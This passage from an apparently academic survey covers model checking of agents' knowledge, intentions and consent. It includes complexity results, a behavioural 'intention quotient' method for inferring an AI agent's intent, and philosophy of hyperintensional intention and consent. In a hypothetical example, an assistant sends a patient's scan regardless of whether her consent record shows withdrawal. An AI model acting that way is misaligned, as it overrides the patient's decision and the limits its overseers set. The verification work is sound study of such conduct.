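In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) connect BDI programs to ATL, the logic of what agents can achieve. They restrict an agent's strategies to those that its plans, goals and beliefs support. A designer can then check whether an agent that is physically able to do something also has the plans to do it.

Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, instead uses MCMAS to generate the plans. The paper's tool, ATLantis, takes a goal written in ATL and runs MCMAS for every combination of things the agent might know or be unsure of. It turns each strategy MCMAS finds into an AgentSpeak plan for an agent with those beliefs. In the test game, two agents who are unsure of their positions have to meet at a treasure and mine it together. ATLantis produced 11,025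 plans for one of them, and generating the results took just under five minutes.

Each of these plans begins by dropping all the agent's existing intentions, because the agent needs a new plan only when its beliefs have changed. An assistant built this way would reconsider sending the scan as soon as it learned that Ada had withdrawn. But ATLantis can model uncertainty for only one agent at a time and assumes all the others are fully informed. Léveillé has tried it only on this game, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of variables.

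### Inferring intention from behaviour

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no stack of intentions to inspect. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes judging such an agent by how well its choices serve a supposed aim. Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the method more fully.

The method models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a transition system in which the agent chooses an action in each state and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy specifies which action it takes in each state. For a given state and a supposed aim, a probabilistic model checker calculates three probabilities:

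- P_max, the probability of reaching the aim under the policy that serves it best
- P_min, the probability under the policy that serves it worst
- P_agent, the probability under the agent's own policy

Two measures follow from these:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency is how much difference the agent's choices can make. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent does everything it can to bring about the aim, and 0 if it does everything it can to avoid it. A high quotient is weak evidence of intention when agency is low, because the outcome then hardly depends on what the agent does. Cano Córdoba assesses a whole sequence of states by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to states with more agency.

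The analyst also chooses which policies to compare the agent with. In Cano Córdoba's main example, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where a parked truck blocked the view and a puddle made the road slippery. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because it would be unfair to judge the agent against a car that doesn't drive.

Cano Córdoba counts the evidence as sufficient only if average agency is at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more is then evidence that the collision was intentional, and one of 0.25 or less is evidence that it was not. In the sequence of states leading to the accident, the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18. The car had behaved almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, but it could have done little to change the outcome.

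The next step is to look at similar situations where the agent's choices might have mattered more. Cano Córdoba varied the location and slipperiness of the wet stretch, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view. With 20 such variations added to the original sequence, both measures passed their thresholds, and the method found evidence of intentional behaviour. This was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian whenever it could. The model had about 120,000 states, and the individual checks generally took less than a second.

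Cano Córdoba also uses the quotient to define commitment. An agent is committed to an aim if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the aim is still reasonably likely to be achievable but not yet almost certain. This resembles single-minded commitment, but it is determined from the agent's choices and needs no record of its goals.

The method provides evidence of an intention but does not identify one. A random agent can score highly by chance, and an agent with a different aim can score highly if the same actions serve both aims. An agent that does have the intention may score lower because its training ended too early or because it is balancing several aims. The thresholds are also a matter of judgement, and Cano Córdoba suggests setting them according to the standard of proof each inquiry requires.

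### Did the assistant intend it or fail to notice?

Suppose Ada withdraws her consent, but the scan goes out before her notice arrives. The sender could be an assistant that sends scans only when the record shows consent, or one that sends them whatever the record shows. Either would have had a record showing consent and intended to send the scan, so we can't tell from the event which one sent it. The difference is that the first would have withheld the scan if the notice had arrived in time.

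| Approach | What determines whether the assistant intends to send | What separates the two assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Finite BDI model | the modeller's intention automaton | different automata, if the modeller writes them |
| Observation-based model | the intention runs that fit its local state | different runs after a notice of withdrawal, if the modeller writes them |
| AJPF | the goals and plans in the interpreter's memory | whether it keeps a plan to send once it no longer believes that Ada consents |
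| Behavioural measure | how well its policy serves the supposed aim | what it does once the notice has arrived |

The first two approaches can distinguish between the assistants only if the modeller has described them differently, so they do not help in investigating a running program.

With AJPF, an investigator can check the program against

always (I(assistant, sent) → B(assistant, consents))

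The second assistant violates this formula. The counterexample is a run of its program in which it has a plan to send the scan but does not believe that Ada consents. The first assistant satisfies the formula if it drops its plan in the same reasoning cycle in which it learns of the withdrawal. To find cases where it missed the withdrawal, the investigator can search for states where I(assistant, sent) and B(assistant, consents) are true but Ada does not consent. The Java model of the environment must then represent her actual consent separately from the notices that reach the assistant, much as the aircraft model separates a possible collision from what the radar reports.

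The behavioural measure needs only the assistant's policy and a model of its surroundings. In this example, the supposed aim is "the scan goes out without consent", there is a 10 per cent chance that Ada has already withdrawn her consent when the record shows it, and the assistant must either send the scan now or not at all.

| Situation | P_max | P_min | Agency | Quotient, first assistant | Quotient, second assistant |
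|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the record shows consent | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 (sends) | 1 (sends) |
| the withdrawal has arrived | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (does not send) | 1 (sends) |
| both together | – | – | 0.55 | 0.09 | 1 |

In the first situation, both assistants have the highest possible quotient, but agency is too low to support any conclusion. Adding the second situation raises average agency above Cano Córdoba's threshold of 0.5, so there is then evidence that the second assistant intended to send the scan without consent and the first did not.

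That verdict on the second assistant may be too harsh. Its only goal might be to deliver the scan, whether or not Ada consents. An assistant that was trying to violate her wishes would make the same choices here and get the same score. AJPF could distinguish the two if their programs stored different goals, such as "sent" and "sent without consent", but it would be relying on the names the programmer gave those goals.

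## What the added operators cost

A new operator can increase the computation that the worst inputs require, slow down the checks that people run in practice, and give the modeller more to write before any check can start. These burdens don't always increase together. Intention requires little more computation than knowledge, but much more work from the modeller. Knowledge with perfect recall adds almost no work for the modeller, but checking it can require more computation than any machine could perform.

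### Explicit and compact inputs

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the necessary computation grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. Four terms cover most of the results:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.
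- A non-elementary problem needs more time than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2ⁿ), allows.
- An undecidable problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer for every input.

EXPTIME allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

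The size of the input depends on how the modeller describes the system. Ada's case has two bits, her consent c and the assistant's record r, so an explicit model lists four global states. A hospital with 20 such patients has 40 bits and 2⁴⁰ global states, or about 1.1 trillion. Researchers call this growth state explosion. A compact model of the same hospital needs only 20 copies of a few rules, but an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still take time exponential in the number of patients.

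Lomuscio and Raimondi's *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications* compares CTL with CTLK under the observational semantics. Model checking either logic is P-complete on explicit models and PSPACE-complete on concurrent programs, which are compact models made of small transition systems that run in parallel. Adding the knowledge operator K therefore doesn't change the complexity class for either kind of input.

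Their proof shows why checking K takes little memory. To find out whether Kᵢ φ is false at a state, the algorithm guesses another state, confirms that the system can reach it and that agent i has the same local state there, and tests whether φ is false there. It handles EX φ in much the same way, except that it looks for a transition instead of a matching local state. A global state is a list of local states, so storing the current one takes little memory.

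Lomuscio and Raimondi point out that the BDDs in MCMAS and the SAT solving in Verics can both take exponential time in the worst case. But BDDs often stay small, as MCMAS's results on the muddy children puzzle suggest. A PSPACE-completeness result is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular check will take.

A modeller can sometimes avoid the state explosion. If the 20 patients' notices don't affect one another, checking Ada's four states once covers all of them. Someone then has to justify treating the patients separately, which would be wrong if, for example, their notices shared a queue that could fill up.

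### What memory costs

The agents' memory can affect the difficulty of model checking far more than the presence of a knowledge operator does. Under perfect recall, an agent's local state is its whole history of observations, so even a small explicit model produces infinitely many local states. A checker can handle this by tracking the set of states the agent considers possible after each observation. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets.

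Ada's four states with delayed notices give 15 such sets, but only three ever occur. At the start, the assistant knows the state is (0, 0). From then on, it considers (0, 0) and (1, 0) possible whenever its record is 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 1) possible whenever its record is 1. Remembering earlier records doesn't narrow these sets, because Ada can change her mind in every round.

To decide whether Ada knows that the assistant knows something, the checker has to track which of the assistant's sets Ada considers possible, so it works with sets of sets. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024) establishes exactly how complexity on explicit models grows with a formula's alternation depth. This depth starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time nested knowledge operators switch from one agent to another. K_Ada p and K_Ada ¬K_Ada p both have depth 1, while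 K_Ada K_assistant p has depth 2. Model checking is PSPACE-complete at depth 1 and EXPSPACE-complete at depth 2, and every further level adds another exponential.

No fixed tower of exponentials is enough for every depth, so the problem as a whole is non-elementary. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) attribute the same growth in linear-time logic to this repeated construction of sets. Four states form 2⁴ = 16 sets, counting the empty one. Those 16 sets form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of sets, and the number at the next level has almost 20,000 digits.

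The consent requirement, AG(r → K_assistant c), has depth 1. It also requires an agent to know something, which is easier to check than requiring an agent not to know it. Roughly, specifications of the first kind are called positive and those of the second kind negative. For a logic of knowledge and past time, Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* shows that the complexity of checking positive specifications is polynomial in the size of the system, whatever the depth of nesting, and that the complexity of checking negative ones is exponential.

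To refute the consent requirement, a checker needs only two runs that look the same to the assistant and end with r = 1, one of them without Ada's consent at the end. It can find them by searching pairs of states, and Ada's model has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. "An eavesdropper never learns whether Ada consents" is harder to check, because the checker must show that every run has a partner that looks the same to the eavesdropper but differs in whether Ada consents.

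Time limits also make checking harder. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) considers formulas that can refer to the past and specify durations, such as "the assistant knows that Ada granted consent within the last 30 days". Under perfect recall, checking these formulas is EXPSPACE-complete even if they never switch between agents. Two histories can look the same to the agent and end in the same state but differ in what happened earlier, so the checker has to track more than the present state.

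Adding common knowledge does not change the complexity class of model checking under the observational semantics, but it makes the problem undecidable under perfect recall. Roughly, one run can encode one stage of a computation, and the chain of steps that defines common knowledge can link each stage to the next. A checker that worked on every such model could then solve the halting problem. The undecidability depends on how far into the future the formulas can refer. Lomuscio and Raimondi list a PSPACE-complete case, for agents that share a clock, in which formulas can use "next" but not "until".

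The clock semantics is less well understood. In an earlier version of their paper, Bozzelli and colleagues stated that CTLK is PSPACE-complete under this semantics, relying on a result that Huang and van der Meyden had announced. The proof turned out to establish only that the problem is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between P and PSPACE.

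A real assistant has limited memory, so its modeller can usually avoid perfect recall by writing that memory into the model and using the observational semantics. Bozzelli and colleagues note that if finite-state machines describe the agents' memory, the complexity of this translation is exponential only in the number of agents. If an assistant keeps its ten previous records as well as the present one, the model needs at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many states.

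### What strategies cost

With perfect information, a checker can evaluate ATL, the logic of what agents can achieve, on an explicit model in time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. Jamroga's *Easy Yet Hard* shows that this result depends on measuring the model by its transitions. If each of k agents has d possible actions, up to dᵏ transitions can leave a single state, so ten agents with two actions each can produce 1,024. Measuring the input by the number of states and agents instead moves ATL model checking from P to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

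Imperfect information makes strategies harder to find. With perfect information, a checker can build a strategy one step at a time, working backwards from the goal. But when an agent can't tell certain states apart, it has to make the same choice in all of them, so the checker has to consider strategies as a whole. Testing a proposed strategy is still quick, because once the agents' choices are fixed, only an ordinary temporal property is left to check. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to test form the class NP. Checking ATL with imperfect information and no memory is complete for Δ₂P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

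Jamroga reports that, for compact models, model checking ATL is surprisingly harder with perfect information (EXPTIME-complete) than with imperfect information (PSPACE-complete). This is because these models list every agent's local states, and an agent with imperfect information needs only one choice for each of them. An agent with perfect information needs a choice for each global state, and there can be exponentially more global states than local ones.

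The reversal disappears if Boolean variables describe the local states too. An agent that sees 20 Boolean variables then has 2²⁰ local states, or about a million, and its strategy needs a choice for each one. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that model checking ATL with imperfect information is P^NEXP-complete under this assumption. This class resembles Δ₂P, except that the questions answered for free can have exponentially long proposed solutions. The result corrects an earlier paper that put the problem in a smaller class.

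Their format is also closer to the tools' input, because MCMAS and MCK models translate naturally into it. They warn that results for explicit models can substantially understate the computing resources a practical verifier needs.

The complexity of model checking also depends on what counts as being able to do something. Suppose a formula says that the assistant can bring about some result in the next step. On one reading, the assistant needs a choice that works from the actual state. He et al. place this one-step problem in PSPACE for compact models. On the other reading, the choice must work from every state the assistant considers possible, and the problem is P^NEXP-complete. The second reading suits Ada's assistant better, since it has to act on the information it has.

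### Probabilities and quantifiers

A hospital might accept a weaker condition than knowledge, such as letting the assistant send the scan only if the probability that Ada consents, given what the assistant has observed, is at least 95 per cent. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) studies operators for such probabilities in finite systems where every transition has a known probability. Under perfect recall, model checking is undecidable even for very simple formulas about a single agent's probability.

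The clock semantics helps only partly, because model checking is still undecidable for simple formulas that multiply probabilities together. Other questions involve the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. Mathematicians posed it in the 1930s, and it was still open when van der Meyden and Patra wrote.

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every model and formula, but a checker may still answer the question about Ada. The tools that van der Meyden and Patra discuss limit how many steps ahead a formula can cover. A hospital could check whether the rule holds for the next 30 rounds, but a positive result would not show that it holds after that.

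Quantifiers such as "every patient" are less of a problem if the model has a fixed list of individuals, because the modeller can replace the quantifier with one copy of the formula for each individual. A requirement about each of 1,000 patients and each of 50 recipients becomes 50,000 copies, and another quantifier would multiply that number again.

Quantifying over sets takes more computation, because each added element doubles the number of possible sets. *Epistemic Skills Reasoning about Knowledge and Oblivion* (Liang and Wáng, 2025) defines a logic that quantifies over sets of "epistemic skills", meaning anything that helps an agent tell situations apart, including access to a file. In this logic, a fact is knowable if some set of additional skills would let the agent know it. Model checking on explicit models is in P without these quantifiers and PSPACE-complete with them.

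In Ada's case, a designer could ask whether some combination of extra data feeds would be enough for the assistant to know that she consents. The designer only has to check the case where the assistant has every feed, because that works at least as well as giving it some of them. Formulas that alternate between "for every set" and "for some set" may have no such shortcut, and 20 feeds form about a million sets.

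### The results by type of model

| Language | Model | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL, and CTLK with the observational semantics | explicit | P-complete | Lomuscio and Raimondi |
| CTL, and CTLK with the observational semantics | compact (concurrent programs) | PSPACE-complete | Lomuscio and Raimondi |
| CTLK with the clock semantics | explicit | in PSPACE, and at least as hard as every level of the polynomial hierarchy | Bozzelli and colleagues |
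| CTLK with perfect recall | explicit | PSPACE-complete at alternation depth 1, with another exponential for each further level | Bozzelli and colleagues |
| CTLK with perfect recall and common knowledge | explicit | undecidable | Bozzelli and colleagues |
| ATL, perfect information | explicit, measured by transitions | P-complete | Jamroga |
| ATL, perfect information | compact | EXPTIME-complete | Jamroga |
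| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | explicit, measured by transitions | Δ₂P-complete | Jamroga |
| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | compact, with a list of local states | PSPACE-complete | Jamroga |
| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | compact, with Boolean variables | P^NEXP-complete | He and colleagues |
| One agent's probabilities, perfect recall | explicit, with transition probabilities | undecidable | van der Meyden and Patra |
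| Knowledge with quantifiers over skill sets | explicit | PSPACE-complete | Liang and Wáng |
| CTL with belief, desire and intention | explicit, with finitely many time points | polynomial time | La Torre and Parlato, reporting Rao and Georgeff |
| CTL with belief, desire and intention | compact (one transition system per world) | PSPACE-complete | La Torre and Parlato |

### Is intention costlier than knowledge?

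On compact models, model checking is PSPACE-complete for both CTLK and CTL with belief, desire and intention. The difference between the first and last rows of the table doesn't show that intention is much harder to check than knowledge, because the first row is for explicit models and the last is for compact ones.

The combined graph in La Torre and Parlato's algorithm has on the order of n × χⁿ × η³ vertices, where n is the number of worlds, χ is the maximum number of states per world, and η is the maximum number of states per automaton. The factor χⁿ dominates. Their beer-fetching robot has six worlds with three states each, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations of states. Twenty worlds of the same size would give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

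This growth comes from combining local states, not from the intention operator. Twenty parallel processes with three local states each also have 3²⁰ combined states, even when the formulas being checked are purely temporal. Once the state graph is built, evaluating INTEND is much like evaluating AX.

The bound can also be far too high. The robot's four belief worlds have the same transitions, so all four are always in the same state, out of three possible states. Its two desire worlds are either both in that state or both blank, and they are blank when the events so far cannot happen in them. At most six combinations can therefore occur.

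The proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard helps to separate the effect of the operator from that of the compact input. It starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which "for all" or "there is" governs every true-or-false variable. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, and La Torre and Parlato translate any such formula into a model-checking problem. Take

for all x₁ there is x₂ such that x₁ ↔ x₂

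This is true, because x₂ can simply copy x₁. The translation works as follows:

1. Create one world for each variable, w₁ and w₂. The worlds move in step, and each step has two branches, "true" and "false". The first step sets x₁ and the second sets x₂.
2. In w₁, make p₁ true at the end if the first step took the branch "true". In w₂, make p₂ true at the end if the second step did. Neither world records the other's variable.
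3. Make a₁ true everywhere in w₁ and nowhere in w₂, and a₂ true everywhere in w₂ and nowhere in w₁.
4. Make both worlds belief-accessible from each other and from themselves at all times.
5. Replace x₁ with BEL(¬a₁ ∨ p₁). In w₂ the part in brackets is always true, because a₁ is false there. In w₁ it is true only if p₁ is. The belief is therefore true exactly when the first step set x₁ to true. Replace x₂ in the same way.
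6. Replace "for all x₁" with AX and "there is x₂" with EX.

The result, evaluated at the start of w₂, is

AX EX (BEL(¬a₁ ∨ p₁) ↔ BEL(¬a₂ ∨ p₂))

| First step | Second step | BEL(¬a₁ ∨ p₁) | BEL(¬a₂ ∨ p₂) | Same value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | true | false | no |
| false | true | false | true | no |
| false | false | false | false | yes |

After any first step, some second step leads to a "yes", so the formula is true. If AX replaced EX, the formula would be false, just as "for all x₁ and all x₂, x₁ ↔ x₂" is false.

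With 20 variables, the worlds in this construction have about 1,200 states in total, but they represent 2²⁰ (about a million) assignments. No single world contains a whole assignment, and the belief operator forms one by combining information from every world at once.

The proof needs only one attitude operator, and La Torre and Parlato note that desire or intention would do equally well. Knowledge would also work, because every world in the construction is accessible from every other, which is how K behaves for an agent that can't tell any of the worlds apart. The proof uses nothing specific to intention, such as commitment or the conditions for dropping a plan.

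The jump to PSPACE requires both an operator that links the worlds, such as BEL, and an input that describes the worlds separately. Without BEL, a formula evaluated in w₂ depends only on w₂, so a checker can ignore the other worlds and the problem stays in P. If the modeller supplied the combined graph as an explicit model, the check would take time polynomial in the graph's size, but the graph could be exponentially larger than the original description.

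In these results, intention and knowledge are equally hard to check in the same format, and knowledge with perfect recall can be far harder to check than either.

### When there is no model yet

Intention does take more computation than knowledge in one version of a different problem, satisfiability. This is the problem of deciding whether any model satisfies a formula, whereas model checking tests a given model. A designer can use satisfiability to find requirements that contradict each other before building a model. For example, no model can satisfy all three of the requirements "the scan arrives on every path", "the scan never arrives unless Ada has consented" and "on some path Ada never consents".

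*Complexity issues in multiagent logics* (Dziubiński, Verbrugge and Dunin-Kȩplicz, 2006) reports that satisfiability for one agent's knowledge or belief, without temporal operators, is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. For goals or intentions it is PSPACE-complete, even with one agent. This is probably because "the agent knows that it knows p" reduces to "the agent knows p", so nesting adds nothing, while "the agent intends to intend p" does not reduce to "the agent intends p" in these logics.

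The difference disappears with several agents, since knowledge and belief are then PSPACE-complete too. Combining individual beliefs, goals and intentions doesn't raise the complexity further. Collective intentions raise it to EXPTIME-complete, but common belief alone already does that.

*Taming the Complexity of Linear Time BDI Logics* (Bulling and Hindriks, 2011) adds belief, desire and intention operators for several agents to LTL, the standard logic of single runs. Satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL alone, and imposing realism or weak realism doesn't change this. The problem becomes NP-complete if temporal operators are never nested and the nesting of attitudes has a fixed limit.

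### What the modeller has to write

K needs no additions to Ada's model, and perfect recall is an option in MCK. ATL needs the agents' actions, which an interpreted system already contains. A probability operator also needs estimates of how often Ada changes her mind and how long the channel delays her notices.

Of the added operators, INTEND requires the modeller to write the most. In La Torre and Parlato's format, the robot's uncertainty about two facts takes four belief worlds, and an agent unsure about ten independent facts could need 2¹⁰ = 1,024, before the modeller writes any worlds for desire or intention. In an interpreted system, the same ten facts are ten Boolean variables that the agent can't see, and the checker computes which combinations are compatible with the agent's local state.

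A script could generate the 1,024 belief worlds from a list of the facts, but someone had to decide what the agent intends in each situation before it could generate the intention worlds. AJPF avoids this work for agents written in BDI languages, but its checks are slower.

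## Why swapping equivalent descriptions causes trouble

Ada agreed that the assistant could send her scan to the trial coordinator, who is also her insurer's adviser. If one person always holds both jobs, "the scan goes to the trial coordinator" and "the scan goes to the insurer's adviser" are true in exactly the same states. An argument that this makes model checkers unreliable about intention and consent runs as follows:

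1. Standard checkers evaluate a formula as the set of states in which it is true.
2. Two descriptions that are true in the same states of the model give the same set.
3. A person can intend, or consent to, something under one description and not under the other.
4. So a checker's operators for intention and consent will sometimes give the wrong answer.

Premise 1 is true of the labelling algorithm, which passes only the set of states to the next operator. In a BDD-based checker, equivalent formulas produce the same diagram if the variable order stays fixed. AJPF is an exception because it looks up goals by name in the interpreter's memory, so it can find the goal "sent to coordinator" but not "sent to adviser" in the same state.

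Premise 2 follows from premise 1, but the words "of the model" matter because a modeller can add states in which the two descriptions do not coincide, since someone else could have been the insurer's adviser. Adding states doesn't help with statements that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. If premise 3 holds only for descriptions that happen to coincide, model checkers need richer models. If it also holds for descriptions that necessarily coincide, they need a hyperintensional operator.

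### Intending one thing and not its equivalent

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, defend the more demanding claim. They write Iφ for "the agent intends φ" and ⊞φ for "φ is true in every world", and consider four closure principles:

| Closure under | Principle |
|---|---|
| logical entailment | if φ → ψ is a logical truth, so is Iφ → Iψ |
| necessary entailment | ⊞(φ → ψ) → (Iφ → Iψ) |
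| logical equivalence | if φ ↔ ψ is a logical truth, so is Iφ ↔ Iψ |
| necessary equivalence | ⊞(φ ↔ ψ) → (Iφ ↔ Iψ) |

The usual objection to the entailment principles is the side-effect problem. Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling may know that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. Khaitovich and Özgün use the term more broadly, counting a logic as having this problem if it contains any of the four principles. The case against the equivalence principles needs separate examples, and Khaitovich and Özgün offer three.

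In the first example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance of losing them to 50 per cent. By accepting treatment, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of saving his teeth, but not a 50 per cent chance of losing them.

The second concerns a taxpayer in a monarchy where the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. In every world that respects the kingdom's customs, "her taxes are paid" is true exactly when "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" is true. She knows this but intends only to pay her taxes.

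The third is a clerk at a railway station with two platforms, where a train leaves each platform every hour. A customer asks for train (2;13), and the clerk looks for that number in a pile of 48 tickets. The clerk knows that this is the 13:00 train from platform 2, but intends nothing about times or platforms, which don't matter for finding the right ticket.

Ignorance can't explain these cases, since all three people know the equivalence. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the first two by a control constraint, under which people can intend only what they believe they control. This constraint is harder to apply to the dental patient, because accepting treatment produces both a 50 per cent chance of rescue and a 50 per cent chance of loss, while refusing it produces neither. Khaitovich and Özgün cite recent accounts on which an agent controls an outcome only if the agent's actions are central to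 explaining it. These accounts help with the taxpayer, since the monarch's habits explain the ceremonies, but it is less clear how they help with the patient.

The taxpayer and clerk examples are more convincing, but they don't establish the more demanding claim. Suppose the railway reschedules train (2;13) to 13:10 without renumbering it. The clerk would hand over the same ticket, which suggests that the time was never part of the aim. But this test relies on a situation where the descriptions are no longer equivalent, and a modeller could add that situation as a state. Only the dental equivalence is a matter of arithmetic, so no added state could separate its descriptions. Khaitovich and Özgün compare that case to framing effects, which many people regard as lapses of rationality, so a critic could say that a rational patient would intend both or neither.

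### Intentions as answers to a decision problem

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein had already proposed that people's intentions depend on their decision problem, the practical question they are trying to answer. They represent it as a partition of the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete solution. The clerk's partition has 49 cells, one for each ticket and one for the worlds in which the customer gets none. "The customer has a ticket for a 13:00 train" covers exactly two cells, (1;13) and (2;13), so it counts as a partial solution, and the account wrongly implies that the clerk intends it. Since cells are sets of worlds, no partition can separate two basic statements that are true in the same worlds.

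Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as objects with no internal structure, and the modeller specifies which problems each basic statement would help to solve. Their truth clause is

M, w ⊨ Iα if and only if R(w) ⊆ α and f(w) ∈ s(α).

R(w) is the set of worlds in which the agent achieves everything it intends at w, and α also stands for the set of worlds where the statement α is true. The agent's decision problem at w is f(w), and s(α) is the set of problems that α bears on. So the agent intends α at w if α is true in every world in R(w) and bears on f(w). Under the rules for compound statements, a compound bears on a problem exactly when every basic statement in it does.

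A model with a single world w is enough to refute the closure principles. Two basic statements, p and q, are true at w, and R(w) contains only w. The three problems are a, b and their combination c. Statement p bears on a and c, q bears on b and c, and the agent is working on a.

In Ada's case, p could be "the scan goes to the trial coordinator" and q could be "the scan goes to the insurer's adviser". The question a could be "which researcher gets the scan?" and b could be "what does the insurer's side receive?"

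| Formula | True wherever the intentions succeed? | Bears on a? | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| q | yes | no | no |
| p ∨ q | yes | no | no |
| p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) | yes | no | no |

Since p and q are true in all the same worlds, the row for q refutes both principles about necessity. Khaitovich and Özgün note that the same model refutes the other two. The last two rows show how, since p ∨ q follows logically from p, and p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) is logically equivalent to p. These refutations require no extra worlds, so the operator is hyperintensional.

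Intention is still closed under some inferences. Agents never intend both α and ¬α, and they intend a conjunction exactly when they intend both parts. They also intend any necessary consequence of their intentions that bears on their decision problem.

This restricted closure has the strange result that people who ignore a side effect don't count as intending it, but people who weigh it and accept it with regret do. Suppose the dentist's patient has to choose between a painful filling and a painless extraction, and avoiding pain would solve part of the problem. Then being in pain also bears on the problem, because under Khaitovich and Özgün's rules a statement and its negation always bear on the same problems. If the patient reluctantly chooses the filling, there is pain in every world where the plan succeeds, so the patient counts as intending it. A modeller could avoid this by stipulating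 that pain has no bearing on the decision, but that is hard to believe when the patient has just weighed it.

### BPICTL and believed equivalence

*A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) presents BPICTL, a logic that adds belief, preference and intention to CTL. Belief is modelled with an ordinary accessibility relation. Intention is modelled with neighbourhood semantics, in which each agent has a family of sets of states at every state. The agent intends φ at a state if the set of states where φ is true belongs to the agent's family there.

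A family can contain one set without containing the larger sets that include it. Taken alone, the truth clause therefore blocks closure under entailment, because a patient's family can include the states with a filled tooth and leave out the states with pain. But it can't separate statements that have the same set, and Cao derives closure under provable equivalence as a corollary. An axiom called BI1 goes further:

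(B(φ ↔ ψ) ∧ Iφ) → Iψ

An agent that intends φ therefore intends everything it believes equivalent to φ. The taxpayer knows what the monarch does with the money, so according to BI1 she intends the ceremonies.

BI1 also conflicts with another of Cao's axioms, which says that agents intend only what they prefer, believe false now and believe possible later:

Iφ → (Pφ ∧ B¬φ ∧ B EF φ)

The conflict is an inference from the axioms, and Cao does not report it. Suppose the assistant intends that the scan reach the coordinator.

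1. By the second axiom, it believes that the scan has not reached the coordinator.
2. It also believes that 0 = 1 is false. It therefore believes that the two statements have the same truth value, which is all that ↔ requires.
3. By BI1, it intends that 0 = 1.
4. By the second axiom again, it believes that 0 = 1 can become true later, which the axioms for belief and time rule out.

So no agent in BPICTL can intend anything. The example model in Cao's paper is consistent with this, since its agents have no intentions. A possible repair is to apply BI1 only when the agent believes AG(φ ↔ ψ), meaning that the equivalence will always hold. That blocks step 3, because the assistant believes the scan can still arrive later, and so does not believe the equivalence will always hold. But if the taxpayer thinks the monarch's custom is permanent, she would still intend the ceremonies.

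Cao's model-checking algorithm does not depend on these axioms. It finds the set of states where φ is true and checks whether each state's family contains that set. Cao reports no implementation. The input could be large, because the number of sets a family can contain grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Does consent depend on the description?

Philosophers who think that consent depends on descriptions usually start from referential opacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* illustrates it with Lois Lane, who realises that Superman is Superman. If "Clark Kent" replaces one "Superman", the sentence no longer describes what she realises, although both names refer to the same man.

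O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent is opaque in this way because people always consent to a proposal under some description. In O'Neill's view, consent doesn't automatically extend to the proposal's logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific features. For example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise includes "under a certain description" in the structure of consent.

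Stilz (2014), in *Reading Onora O'Neill*, describes Neil Manson's case of parents who agreed that surgeons could remove and keep "tissue" from their babies who had died. The surgeons took the word to include hearts and other organs, but the parents did not, and would have refused if they had. More detailed forms can reduce such misunderstandings, but O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, calls complete, wholly specific consent an illusion.

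There are also reasons to think consent depends less on descriptions than this. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, points out that people seem able to consent to a surprise without having even a rough idea of what it will be. Dougherty is still inclined to think that valid consent requires a basic understanding of the act, but finds the case for this much weaker than others have supposed. Liberto (2017), in *Intention and sexual consent*, argues that people can consent to something without intending all its features, as when they consent to a gamble. Liberto also distinguishes consent *de re*, which concerns a particular person or thing, from consent *de dicto*, which concerns whoever or whatever fits a description.

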